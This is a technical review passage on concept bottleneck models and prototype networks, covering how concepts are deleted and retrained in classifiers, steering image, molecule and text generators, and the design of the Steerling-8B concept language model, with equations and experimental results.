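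Suppose the score for "table" is 2 × dog + 1 × fur + 1 × wood. Deleting the first term halves the total weight for "table", so other classes then tend to score higher. A second version of the edit restores the total by rescaling the remaining weights, here doubling each to 2. The table shows average accuracy over the ten tests. Fine-tuning retrains the label predictor on images like those in the test, which an editor would not normally have.

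| Model | Unedited | Weight deleted | Deleted and rescaled | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | 65.6% | 68.6% | 75.0% | 85.9% |
| With a side channel | 65.7% | 67.2% | 71.3% | 86.1% |

Most of the improvement came from rescaling. The model with a side channel improved less, probably because the side channel still held information about the dog.

In a second experiment, 30 machine learning researchers and practitioners chose which concepts to delete. They saw the ten concepts with the largest weights for the affected class, but nobody told them what was wrong with the training images. On average they deleted between three and four concepts in 34 seconds, and accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0 to 71.9 percent. Deleting the same number at random lowered it to 60.4 percent. All 30 people improved their models on average, though only eight did so in every test. The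 side channel made little difference this time, as accuracy in models with it rose from 64.2 to 73.6 percent.

This is a much larger benefit for the time people spent than the studies of single corrections found. But the faults were easy to spot, since it takes no expertise to see that "cat" shouldn't count towards "keyboard".

### How a deleted concept comes back

A dog in the photograph also raises the score for "fur". If the dog raises the "dog" score by 1 and the "fur" score by 0.5, it added 2.5 to the table score before the edit. Deleting the weight of "dog" reduces that contribution to 0.5, but rescaling then raises it to 1. Retraining the label predictor could restore more of the dog's influence, because "fur" still predicts tables in the training images.

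*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) tested concept removal in practice. One of its datasets was Waterbirds, where water birds mostly appear on water and land birds on land. Six people deleted the concepts that seemed irrelevant from post-hoc bottleneck models. The table gives accuracy for the worst-scoring group, such as water birds on land.

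| Edit | Waterbirds | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Concepts deleted | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Deleted, then ordinary retraining | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Deleted, then retraining against the bias | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Deletion alone made the models worse. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that these models, which had only 10 to 30 concepts, had largely ignored the birds' features in favour of the background. Ordinary retraining helped on Waterbirds, but it also led the models to rely on the background again. The five most important concepts for land birds had included "forest" and "tree" before the deletion, and included "bamboo" after retraining.

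The more successful method, CBDebug, uses the scores of the deleted concepts to work out which training images show the bias. It then gives each image a weight:

$$u = \frac{P(\text{class})\,P(\text{background})}{P(\text{class and background})}$$

Suppose half the birds are water birds, half the backgrounds are water, and 95 percent of birds are on the matching background. A water bird on water gets a weight of $0.25/0.475 = 0.53$, and a water bird on land gets $0.25/0.025 = 10$. With these weights, the background no longer predicts the class, so retraining is less likely to replace "forest" with "bamboo". Concept scores are continuous, so in practice a small classifier estimates the ratio.

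CBDebug also mixes pictures of the deleted concepts into images that fit the bias, without changing their class labels. On Waterbirds, reweighting alone reached 55.6 percent and the mixed images alone 25.9 percent, so reweighting accounts for the gain. Results varied widely between sessions, with a standard deviation of 16 points for the full method.

Deletion can also remove too much. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) gives the example of penguins that usually appear in snow. A classifier trained to detect snow may partly detect penguins, so removing its "snow" direction from the network also removes information about penguins. The paper's method jointly estimates one direction for the background and another for the animal, so that neither direction captures the other concept.

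### Estimating what retraining would do

Retraining can take hours, and a model in use may need many small changes. In *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) estimate the result of retraining without actually retraining the model. Their method covers correcting concept labels in the training data, removing concepts, and adding or deleting training examples. They write that it extends to adding concepts, but they don't derive or test that case.

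For corrected labels, the new concept half of the model is approximately

$$\bar{g} = \hat{g} - H^{-1} \sum_{(i,j)} \left[ \nabla L_C^j(\hat{g}(x_i), \tilde{c}_i) - \nabla L_C^j(\hat{g}(x_i), c_i) \right]$$

Here $\hat{g}$ is the current parameters, $c_i$ the old labels and $\tilde{c}_i$ the corrected ones. The sum runs over the corrected labels. Each gradient $\nabla L_C^j$ gives how the loss for concept $j$ changes with the parameters, and the Hessian $H$ describes how sharply the total loss curves.

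For example, suppose a model with one parameter predicts the same bone-spur score for every knee and minimises half the sum of squared errors over ten knees, six of which are labelled "spur". The best score is the average label, 0.6. If one of the six labels was wrong, correcting it from 1 to 0 raises the gradient by 1. The update divides this change by the Hessian, which is 10, and subtracts the result from the score. This gives 0.5, the same as retraining. A neural network's loss is not quadratic, so the update only estimates the result of retraining.

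Changing the concept predictor also changes the label predictor's inputs, so the label predictor needs its own update. Removing a concept also leaves the new model with fewer parameters than the old one, so Lin and colleagues hold the removed concept's last-layer parameters at zero during the update and delete them afterwards. They also approximate the Hessian, which is too large to compute exactly for a deep network.

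On the knee x-rays, correcting labels by retraining took 298 minutes, while the estimate took 2.4 minutes. The retrained model scored 0.883 on F1, which balances false alarms against misses, and the edited model scored 0.881. When the researchers removed a random knee concept, the retrained model scored 0.845 and the edited model 0.841. Errors could build up over repeated edits, so they also ran ten rounds on the bird data, each starting from the previous estimate. For concept removal, the edited model stayed slightly behind the retrained one, but the gap did not grow.

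Deleting training examples did not remove every trace of them from the model. Lin and colleagues used an attack that scores how likely a model is to have been trained on a given example. The average score was 0.0635 for training examples and 0.0495 for others. Deleting the training examples lowered their average score to 0.0521, which closes about four fifths of the gap. Lin and colleagues conclude that the method satisfies the requirement for deletion, but someone with a legal right to erasure might object that about a fifth of the gap remains.

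These results show that the edit is close to retraining, which is useful for correcting wrong labels. This closeness is weaker evidence that the model has stopped using a removed concept, because Enouen and Galhotra found that retraining on biased data can bring the same information back. In Lin and colleagues' bird results, removing the ten most influential of the 112 attributes lowered the F1 score only from about 0.78 to just under 0.755, which suggests that the remaining concepts can make up for much of what was removed. Their labels describe whole species, so the other 102 attributes still carry a lot of information about the missing ones.

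### Comparing images with stored parts

Prototype networks don't need a list of concepts. They classify an image by comparing its parts with parts of training images, called prototypes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet. It first turns a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid, with a vector $z$ for each cell. Each prototype $p_j$ is a vector of the same length, and its similarity to the photograph is

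$$s_j(x) = \max_{z} \ln \frac{\|z - p_j\|^2 + 1}{\|z - p_j\|^2 + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The maximum picks out the best-matching cell. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, a squared distance of 0.01 gives a similarity of 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 gives 0.7.

The bird model starts with ten prototypes for each species. During training, the network replaces each prototype with the nearest vector from a real photograph of its species, so a person can look at the part it came from. To score a species, the last layer multiplies the photograph's similarity to each prototype by a weight and adds the results. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head matched a stored head with a similarity of 6.5 and the wing matched a stored wing with 4.4. If both weights are 1, these prototypes add 10.9 to the species' score, and deleting the wing prototype reduces their contribution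 to 6.5. Chen and colleagues' networks were at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones, and some were more accurate.

A prototype has no name, so its meaning depends on what a person sees in the picture. A prototype that shows a patch of sky is easy to recognise as irrelevant, and setting its weights to zero removes it.

### Removing prototypes for good

After a deletion, further training can produce another prototype of the same kind. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, therefore keep a list of forbidden image parts and add a penalty to the training loss:

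$$\frac{1}{v} \sum_{y} \max_{p \in P_y,\; q \in F_y} s(p, q)$$

Here $v$ is the number of classes, $P_y$ is the set of prototypes for class $y$, and $F_y$ is the set of parts a person has forbidden for that class. The penalty depends on the closest match between a prototype and a forbidden part. A second term rewards the network for keeping prototypes the person has approved.

In a test with five bird species, the researchers added coloured squares to the training photographs of three. Forbidding one example of each square raised the network's accuracy to that of a network trained on clean photographs. An older method did worse even when people had marked the relevant pixels in every training image.

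Natural backgrounds took more work. After a person forbade the tree branches behind one species, the network picked up a chain that also tended to appear with that species. The person accepted every prototype after two rounds of feedback, and the average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.62. On chest x-rays, where the network had relied on marks and other signs of how the images were made, several rounds raised the F1 score for detecting COVID-19 from 0.26 to 0.54, which is a large improvement but still poor.

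Each round requires more training. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, avoid this by working out in advance which last-layer weights $w$ keep the training loss below a limit $\theta$. Near the best weights $w^*$, these are approximately the ones that satisfy

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w - w^*)^\top H (w - w^*) \leq \theta - \ell(w^*)$$

where $\ell$ is the training loss. When a user deletes prototype $j$, the software looks for a solution with $w_j = 0$, which takes seconds. If there isn't one, it tells the user.

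The same formula shows how a deleted prototype can return. Suppose two prototypes both have a weight of 1 and usually respond to the same images, so that

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If a user deletes the first prototype, the best new weight for the second is 1.9, and the loss rises by only 0.095. If the two were unrelated, with zeros in place of 0.9, the second weight would stay at 1 and the loss would rise by 0.5. Deletion raises the loss least when another prototype can substitute for the deleted one. Donnelly and colleagues show a real case in which deleting one prototype roughly doubled the weight of another, although the two looked fairly different.

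Because the limit applies to the training loss, the software will favour weights that still exploit any bias in the training images. The user therefore has to find and delete every prototype that reflects the bias. In a test of this, the researchers put coloured squares on the training photographs of 100 bird species, and 31 people recruited online tried to delete the prototypes that reflected them. Each person deleted 81 prototypes on average. Computation took about two minutes per person, compared with 94 minutes for Bontempelli and colleagues' method. Accuracy fell by 0.5 percentage points, whereas simply setting the deleted prototypes' weights to zero lowered it by 6.4 points.

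Donnelly and colleagues also edited a skin cancer model with 21 prototypes, ten of which looked irrelevant or redundant. Deleting nine of them raised accuracy from 70.4 to 71.0 percent. The software warned against deleting the tenth, and when the researchers deleted it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9 percent. That prototype may have carried real information about the lesion that people could not see in the picture. Or it may have reflected a flaw shared by the training and test images, in which case following the warning would have left the model relying on that flaw.

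### When the network's similarity is not a person's

All these edits assume that the network treats two image parts as similar if and only if they look alike to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) challenge this assumption in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, testing each direction on ProtoPNet.

The researchers first altered photographs so that a prototype would match a different part of the bird better than its original match. They changed each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which a person can hardly see. In one example, a prototype of a head matched the bird's stomach after the change. On 200 correctly classified photographs, the alterations worked for at least one of the five best-matching prototypes in 99.5 percent of cases for one network and 93.0 percent for another. Training on altered images cut the success rates to 34 and 27 percent but also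 lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 20 percentage points.

The second experiment tested a common flaw in data collection rather than a deliberate attack. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of half the species as low-quality JPEG files, as might happen if photographs came from different sources. Accuracy was 80 to 82 percent when the test photographs had the same compression, and 45 to 50 percent when none were compressed. The networks had relied heavily on traces of compression, but their explanations still showed ordinary bird parts, so a user looking for prototypes to delete would have had no reason to pick any of them.

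Compressing random training photographs from every species solved most of this problem. Accuracy on uncompressed photographs rose to between 76 and 78 percent, and similarities became more stable. But a designer would need to suspect compression before trying this, and can't detect it by looking at the prototypes.

Later designs address part of the objection. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) limits how much of the image can affect each cell of the grid, so that a prototype corresponds to a definite part. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) measures how far the highlighted region differs from the pixels that affect the match and offers a training method to reduce the difference. Both help a user see where a match occurs, but the user still can't tell from the location whether the network responded to colour,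 shape or compression.

Human ratings have the same limit, because people can't mark down a fault they can't see. *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining* (2023) asks people to score prototypes from 1 to 5, then trains a model on their ratings to improve the prototypes. The review *This looks like what?* (2025) still describes the meaning of the similarity score as unclear. It suggests changing one property of the image, such as its colour, and checking whether the prototype still responds. Someone editing the model could run that test before deciding which prototypes to delete.

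*Birds look like cars* (2025) describes a more deliberate attack. It replaces a trained network's prototypes with the closest matches from unrelated images so that the prototypes no longer explain anything.

Researchers still rarely ask people whether the matches look right. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) reports prototypes about 17 percent closer to the input image than those of the best earlier model, using two automatic measures that approximate human judgement. Closer prototypes make the matches look more convincing, but they would not expose the compression problem, where the network's matches already looked sensible.

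## Concept layers in image and text generators

The models discussed so far predict an answer that someone can check, such as a severity grade or a species. Generators have no single right output to check against, because if a user turns on "smiling" in a model that draws faces, thousands of different smiling faces would be correct.

### Judging an edit without a right answer

Researchers check whether the requested concept appears, whether everything else stays the same and whether the output is still good. They usually use another model to judge this. For example, *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) uses a language model to give each steered text two scores from 0 to 2, one for its shift towards the concept and one for fluency. It repeats this for 100 concepts at several steering strengths, because a success rate at one strength doesn't show the trade-off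 between shift and fluency.

*Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) requires text that answers a request to keep following the user's instructions as well as being fluent. For images, *MidSteer* (2026) tests edits that turn horses into motorcycles and checks how the same edits affect pictures of cows, pigs and dogs. One earlier method replaced the horses but also visibly altered the dogs.

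The Fréchet inception distance (FID), a common measure for images, compares the statistics of features that a neural network extracts from two sets of images. A lower FID means the sets are more alike. The FID between steered and unsteered images indicates how much an edit changed the images, and the FID between generated and real images indicates quality.

### A concept layer inside an image generator

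*Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* (Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) adds a concept layer to three kinds of image generator: generative adversarial networks (GANs), variational autoencoders (VAEs) and diffusion models. The layer gives each known concept a "present" and an "absent" vector and mixes the two according to the concept's score, as in a concept embedding model.

No list of concepts can describe everything in a face, so the layer also has an unnamed vector, $u$, for the rest. Like a side channel in a classifier, it could carry the named concepts too, and then changing their scores would do little. The training loss therefore has three parts:

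$$L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{con}} + \beta L_{\text{orth}}$$

The first term is the generator's usual loss, and the second rewards correct concept scores. The third is the average absolute cosine similarity between $u$ and each concept's mixed vector $w_i$, which is zero when $u$ is at right angles to every $w_i$.

The unnamed vector can contain concept information even when it is at right angles to the concept vector. Suppose $w$ is $(1, 0)$ and $u$ is $(0, 1)$ for a smiling face, while $w$ is $(-1, 0)$ and $u$ is $(0, -1)$ for any other. Their similarity is always zero, but $u$ still shows exactly which faces are smiling. If a user switches the smile off in $w$, the rest of the generator can still recover it from $u$.

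To test the layer, Ismail and colleagues trained classifiers to detect each concept with at least 98 percent accuracy on real images. They generated 1,000 images in which the classifier did not detect a given concept, switched that concept on, and counted how often the classifier then detected it. The comparison methods either give an ordinary generator the desired concepts as an extra input or use them to guide it.

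| Generator | Birds, 10 concepts | Faces, 8 concepts | Faces, 40 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, best comparison method | 18.5% | 9.2% | 2.9% |
| GAN with concept layer | 21.3% | 25.6% | 23.1% |
| Diffusion, best comparison method | 2.7% | 7.2% | 5.4% |
| Diffusion with concept layer | 14.8% | 13.8% | 12.6% |
| VAE, comparison method | 1.2% | 5.9% | 5.3% |
| VAE with concept layer | 10.7% | 16.3% | 15.5% |

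The concept layer did better in every column, and its advantage remained with 40 concepts. But even the best version failed about three times in four. Its success rate ranged from 54 percent for "male" to 8 percent for "mouth open", where one of the comparison methods did better.

Removing the orthogonality loss lowered the GAN's success rate on faces from 25.6 to 19.9 percent, so the loss helps even though it is weak. Removing the unnamed vector lowered the success rate to 16.5 percent and made the images much worse, with an FID of 44.1. With the vector, image quality was about the same as without a concept layer. On faces, one GAN design had an FID of 9.1 with the layer and 9.0 without it.

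The success rates depend heavily on who or what judges the images. The researchers separately intervened on "male" and "smiling" in 50 random faces from a VAE and checked the results themselves. They judged that 87 percent matched the request, whereas the success rates measured with classifiers for those two concepts were 14 and 19 percent. Some faces would have matched before the edit, but even if half did, the classifiers' rates would imply that only about 58 percent matched afterward.

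Ismail and colleagues also trained a diffusion model on data in which they had swapped the labels for the painters Thomas Kinkade and Vincent van Gogh. Turning on "Kinkade" then produced images in Van Gogh's style, so the concept still controlled the style, but under the wrong name. A user could notice this by comparing the image with the concept scores, and then look for the mistake in the training data.

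Later designs change where the concepts go and whether an unnamed channel accompanies them. *Concept Bottleneck Diffusion for Steerable Generation* argues that a concept layer inside the network suits single-step generators such as GANs better than diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise over many steps. It moves the concepts into the compressed representation that the model denoises. *CoCo-Bot* drops the unnamed channel, so all control over an image's content must go through named concepts.

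### Adding concepts to a generator that already works

Training an image generator from scratch is expensive. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents two ways to add concepts to a trained generator without changing it. One, a concept autoencoder, translates the generator's internal representation into concept scores and an unnamed remainder, then back. Its training includes simulated interventions, so that it learns to turn edited scores into a suitable image.

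The other method, the concept controller, is only a small network $\Omega$ that predicts concepts from the internal representation $z$. To intervene, software looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes the predictions match the desired concepts $c^*$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ L_c\big(\Omega(z + \delta),\, c^*\big) \quad \text{with every } |\delta_j| \leq \epsilon$$

Suppose $z$ has 500 numbers, and $\Omega$ computes the logit for "smiling" by multiplying each number by 0.02 and adding the results. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the software can raise each number by 0.5, which adds $500 \times 0.02 \times 0.5 = 5$ to the logit. If the logit was $-2$, the predicted probability of a smile rises from 12 to 95 percent. The procedure comes from adversarial attacks, in which many tiny changes make a classifier give the wrong answer. It carries the same risk, because the controller may predict a smile that the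 generator doesn't draw. The controller also lacks what Madsen and colleagues call nativeness, because its concept scores are not part of the computation that makes the image.

Kulkarni and colleagues report that their methods improved on earlier work by about 25 percent on average and trained 4 to 15 times faster, and they checked the results with human raters. They could not reproduce the 2024 results from the released code, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Their success measure doesn't penalize changes to other content, so an edit that adds a smile but also replaces the person would still count as a success.

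*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds named concepts to a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a trained network's activity into many variables, most of them inactive at any time. On LLaVA, a model that writes text about images, two steerability scores rose from about 0.20, one to 0.26 and the other to 0.25. These scores measure how similar the output is to the concept's name, not how often steering succeeds.

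### Changing one part of a molecule

Molecules allow a stricter test because software can determine exactly which substructures they contain. *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* (Balaji, Kumar and Varshney, 2026) presents a generator for organic molecules with up to nine non-hydrogen atoms, using substructures such as a four-membered ring as concepts. It compares a built-in concept layer and a concept controller with a conditional generator, which receives the desired concepts as an extra input.

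Some combinations of concepts are impossible. For instance, if a list contained both "ring" and "four-membered ring", a user could not sensibly turn on the second and leave the first off. Balaji and colleagues therefore also tried changing the whole list to the most similar combination in the training data that included the requested concept. In both tests, an intervention failed if the new molecule was chemically invalid.

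The table gives results for adding a substructure. Each of the ten concepts is present in roughly half the molecules, and the 35 concepts were chosen to be uncorrelated.

| Intervention and model | 10 concepts, added | 10 concepts, others unchanged | 35 concepts, added | 35 concepts, others unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One concept, conditional generator | 16% | 78% | 15% | 79% |
| One concept, concept layer | 32% | 55% | 14% | 73% |
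| One concept, controller | 19% | 67% | 13% | 71% |
| Realistic combination, conditional generator | 18% | 74% | 19% | 74% |
| Realistic combination, concept layer | 36% | 56% | 25% | 56% |
| Realistic combination, controller | 9% | 85% | 5% | 87% |

With ten concepts, the concept layer added the requested substructure twice as often as the conditional generator, but it also changed far more of the molecule. It preserved 55 percent of the other nine substructures, not much more than the roughly half that would have stayed the same if it had redrawn them at random. Invalid molecules may account for part of this. The controller in the last row preserved 85 percent, but it added the requested substructure only 9 percent of the time, and making no changes at all would have preserved all the other content.

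The limit on the controller's edits, $\epsilon$, has a similar effect. With ten concepts, raising $\epsilon$ from 0.2 to 0.5 increased the controller's success rate from 13 to 19 percent, but the share of other concepts left unchanged fell from 78 to 67 percent.

Balaji and colleagues suspect that concept leakage explains why the layer did not consistently beat the conditional generator. Martínez-García, Vazquez Alvarez and colleagues (2026) report in *A Probabilistic Hard Concept Bottleneck for Steerable Generative Models* that passing hard concept values to a generator consistently improved its steerability, which makes this explanation more plausible. Low concept accuracy could also be a cause. The molecule generator's concept scores agreed with the finished molecule only 62 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the list, while guessing would be right about half the time for the balanced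 lists.

### Scoring the concepts in a text

Ismail and colleagues tested only images, and thought that text would raise the further problem of choosing the concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) applied the method to amino acid sequences, using properties of the whole protein as concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues added a concept layer to trained language models, first to classify ordinary text and then to write it.

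For classification, they asked ChatGPT to list features typical of each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews. This gave between 208 and 476 concepts for each of four datasets. To label the training texts, they used a sentence embedding model, $E$, which turns a text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. The score of concept $c_j$ for text $x$ is

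$$S_j(x) = E(c_j) \cdot E(x)$$

which is high when the text and the concept's name are close in meaning. Labelling the largest datasets took about 1.6 hours. Asking a language model about every concept in every text of the largest one would have taken 267 million queries.

The scores contain mistakes, so Sun and colleagues correct them using each text's correct class. They set a score to zero if it is below zero or if the concept belongs to a different class from the text. Suppose a positive review praises the lobster but complains about the price, and scores 0.5 for "amazing flavours" and 0.4 for "overpriced". The correction leaves the first score at 0.5 and changes the second to 0, because "overpriced" belongs to the negative class.

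In this case the correction removes a true label. "Overpriced" is on the list for negative reviews, so its label is zero in every positive review, even if the customer complained about the price. As with the bird labels that Koh and colleagues assigned by species, the model learns to predict what is typical of the class, so a high score for "overpriced" partly indicates that the review is negative.

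The model learns to reproduce the corrected scores, and a final linear layer turns them into an answer. A penalty pushes most of this layer's weights towards zero, so that each answer depends on a short list of concepts:

$$\lambda\left(0.99\,\|W\|_1 + 0.01 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\|W\|_2^2\right)$$

Here $\|W\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values and $\|W\|_2^2$ is the sum of their squares. This made almost no difference to accuracy in a version built on GPT-2. The table shows accuracy with RoBERTa, another older language model.

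| Model | Film reviews (SST2) | Yelp reviews | News topics (AG News) | Encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept model, uncorrected labels | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
| Concept model, corrected labels | 94.1% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| Opaque model | 94.6% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 99.2% |

The concept model is about as accurate as the opaque one, but only after the correction, which adds information about the answer to the concept labels. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the concepts are right.

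Sun and colleagues also asked online workers whether the texts with the highest scores for a concept matched its name. The average rating was 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for a model whose labels came from a language model. Workers also preferred the concept model's explanations of individual answers. But the comparison model had labels for only 1,000 texts per dataset, and the ratings covered only the five most active concepts in each dataset.

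Film reviews had the lowest rating, 3.47, no better than the comparison model's. One of the film concepts is "great chemistry between actors", but three of the five sentences that most strongly activate it praise a single performer. The concept seems to respond to praise for acting in general, so deleting it to make the model ignore chemistry would probably also remove some of the model's response to other praise for acting.

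Sun and colleagues deleted the concept "overpriced" from the Yelp model, reasoning that people disagree about what counts as expensive. This changed the model's answer from negative to positive for 2,726 test reviews. A separate language model classified 2,162 of them, or 79 percent, as complaining about prices. In a second test, deleting "unappetizing food" changed 370 answers, and 85 percent of those reviews contained that complaint.

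Most of the changes were therefore intended. The other 564 reviews in the first test may have changed because the "overpriced" score also reflected general negativity, which the label correction would encourage. The researchers did not check how many price complaints still counted against a restaurant through related concepts.

### Keeping the concepts out of the unnamed part

A language model has to predict each next token, and a few hundred concepts can't determine whether it should be "the" or "a". Sun and colleagues therefore put an unnamed layer beside the concept layer in the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. A final linear layer combines the two to score every possible token. As in the image generators, information could bypass the named concepts through the unnamed layer.

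Their remedy is a contest during training. A linear classifier tries to identify the concept from the unnamed layer's output, while the unnamed layer learns to leave it guessing. The layer's loss is

$$L_e = \sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

averaged over the training texts, where $p_k$ is the probability that the classifier gives to concept $k$. With four news topics and probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the loss is $-0.94$. It reaches its minimum of $-1.39$ when all four are 0.25. After training, designers discard the classifier.

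This is a more direct safeguard than requiring right angles, because it penalises the unnamed layer whenever a classifier can recover the concept from it. In the earlier face example, the classifier would detect the smile in $u$. A linear classifier can miss information encoded nonlinearly, but the final layer is also linear, so it can't easily use that information either.

To steer the model, Sun and colleagues set the chosen concept to 100 and all the others to 0. The model then generated 100 tokens without a prompt, and a classifier predicted whether the text belonged to the chosen class. The table also gives perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is according to another language model; lower values usually mean more fluent text.

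| Dataset and number of concepts | Success by chance | Success without the contest | Success with it | Perplexity, opaque model | Perplexity, concept model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 | 50% | 57% | 82% | 84.7 | 116.2 |
| Yelp reviews, 2 | 50% | 69% | 95% | 6.6 | 13.0 |
| News topics, 4 | 25% | 52% | 85% | 12.5 | 18.3 |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 | 7% | 21% | 76% | 41.5 | 37.6 |

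The contest raised steering success by 25 to 55 percentage points but hardly changed how accurately the model recognised concepts, which was between 94 and 99 percent with or without it. On the encyclopedia data, a model without the contest identified the class 99 percent of the time but could be steered to it only 21 percent of the time.

Steering without the contest succeeded at two or three times the rate of chance on the datasets with more than two concepts, so Sun and colleagues are too harsh in calling it close to random. Results also depend on the underlying model. The success rate on news topics was 62 percent with Mistral-7B and 90 percent with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

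The evidence on quality is less reassuring. Perplexity was higher than the opaque model's on three of the four datasets, and about twice as high on Yelp. Sun and colleagues consider these differences minor because perplexity can quickly rise to around 500 when a text stops being fluent. But they don't report perplexity separately for steered text, and setting a variable to 100 may put it well outside the range of values it had in training.

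The test also doesn't measure whether other content stays the same, because without a prompt there is nothing to preserve. A user who asks for a summary of a company report and increases the "sports" concept still needs the summary to be accurate, and a classifier that only recognises sports news can't measure that accuracy.

The same method produced a chatbot with four concept variables. Two indicate whether a request is benign or harmful, and two make the response benign or toxic. The chatbot classified 99.96 percent of test requests correctly, and its responses followed the interventions 91 percent of the time. The second figure doesn't show how often the chatbot failed to produce a benign response when set to do so, which is the only kind of failure that is a safety problem. Anyone who can set the variables can also use them to request toxic text.

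All these generation experiments control very few concepts. The classifiers had hundreds, but the text generators have between two and 14, taken from the datasets' class labels. The classes are also mutually exclusive in training, so a user who wants business news about a football club would have to turn on two concepts that the model was never trained on together. Sun and colleagues point out that their automatic scoring could supply more concepts for generation, but they didn't test this. Steerling-8B, which Madsen and colleagues describe, has tens of thousands of concepts.

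## A language model trained with named concepts from the start

Steerling-8B has about eight billion parameters and 33,732 named concepts. Guide Labs trained it to use those concepts from the first step instead of adding them to a finished model. In the full account, published in August 2026, Madsen and colleagues report that by the end of the main training run, the concept layer accounted for most of each prediction, yet the model did not respond reliably when someone steered it with a concept.

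### How the concepts got their names

A trillion tokens are too many to label by hand, so Madsen and colleagues used other models to label them. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a language model, Mistral Small, tag each one, which produced about 14 million different tags. Software then grouped similar tags, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", into 80,000 clusters and discarded the incoherent ones. Mistral Small named the remaining clusters, and merging near-duplicates produced the final library of concepts. A smaller model learned to assign these concepts to any text and labelled the training data, about 11 billion passages.

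Most of the concepts are topics, such as "tenant-landlord legal relations". About 80 describe tone, 38 mark references to demographic groups, and eight concern alignment. By subject, science accounts for 38 percent of the library and medicine for 8 percent.

The labels are rough. On passages the smaller model had not seen, Mistral rated the labels' relevance at an average of 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means the concept is moderately present. In a separate study to check the names of 100 concepts, nine people saw only the words that occur unusually often in passages with each label. They recognised a concept in 55 percent of responses and found the words incoherent in 17 percent. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, raters gave Mistral's names 3.98 out of 5 and names written by people 3.50.

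The names are good when the underlying words form a concept. But the raters judged words from labelled texts, not the variables inside Steerling, so the study can't show that those variables match their names.

### Splitting the hidden state

Steerling is a diffusion language model. It learns by filling in masked tokens, and it writes in blocks of 64 tokens that start out fully masked. At each position its layers produce a hidden state $h$, a vector of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model passes this vector straight to a final linear layer, which scores every possible token. Steerling first splits it into three parts:

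$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon \qquad \hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i$$

Here $k_i$ is the score of named concept $i$, between 0 and 1, and $K_i$ is the model's learned vector for that concept. The part $\hat{u}$ has the same form but uses 101,196 unnamed concepts, which the model develops on its own. The remainder $\varepsilon$ is the part that the concepts do not capture. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at each position, which keeps the list short enough to inspect.

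Because the last layer is linear, the score of each token $y$ is also a sum of three contributions:

$$\ell_y = a_y + b_y + r_y$$

Here $W_y$ holds the last layer's weights for token $y$. The term $a_y = W_y \cdot \hat{k}$ comes from the named concepts, $b_y = W_y \cdot \hat{u}$ from the unnamed ones, and $r_y = W_y \cdot \varepsilon$ from the remainder. Suppose "sports" has a score of 0.5 and $W_y \cdot K_{\text{sports}} = 4$ for the token "goal". The concept then adds $0.5 \times 4 = 2$ to the score of "goal", and switching it off removes exactly 2.

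The three parts add up to $h$ whatever the concepts contain, because the model computes the remainder as $\varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$. Random vectors in place of $K_i$ would give an equally exact sum. The exactness is therefore not evidence that the concepts matter or that their names fit, both of which depend on training. The edit also works only if the remainder keeps its old value, since recalculating it after removing "sports" would put the missing 2 back.

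### What training rewards

The training loss has four terms with equal weights:

$$L_{\text{LM}} + L_{\text{concept}} + L_{\text{rec}} + L_{\text{indep}}$$

The language-modelling term $L_{\text{LM}}$ rewards filling in the right tokens. The concept term compares the concept scores with the labels, but a label says only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage. The model therefore combines the scores from the masked positions:

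$$k_c^{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t})$$

If "sports" scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three positions, the passage scores $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.64$. A high score at one position is enough to match a positive label.

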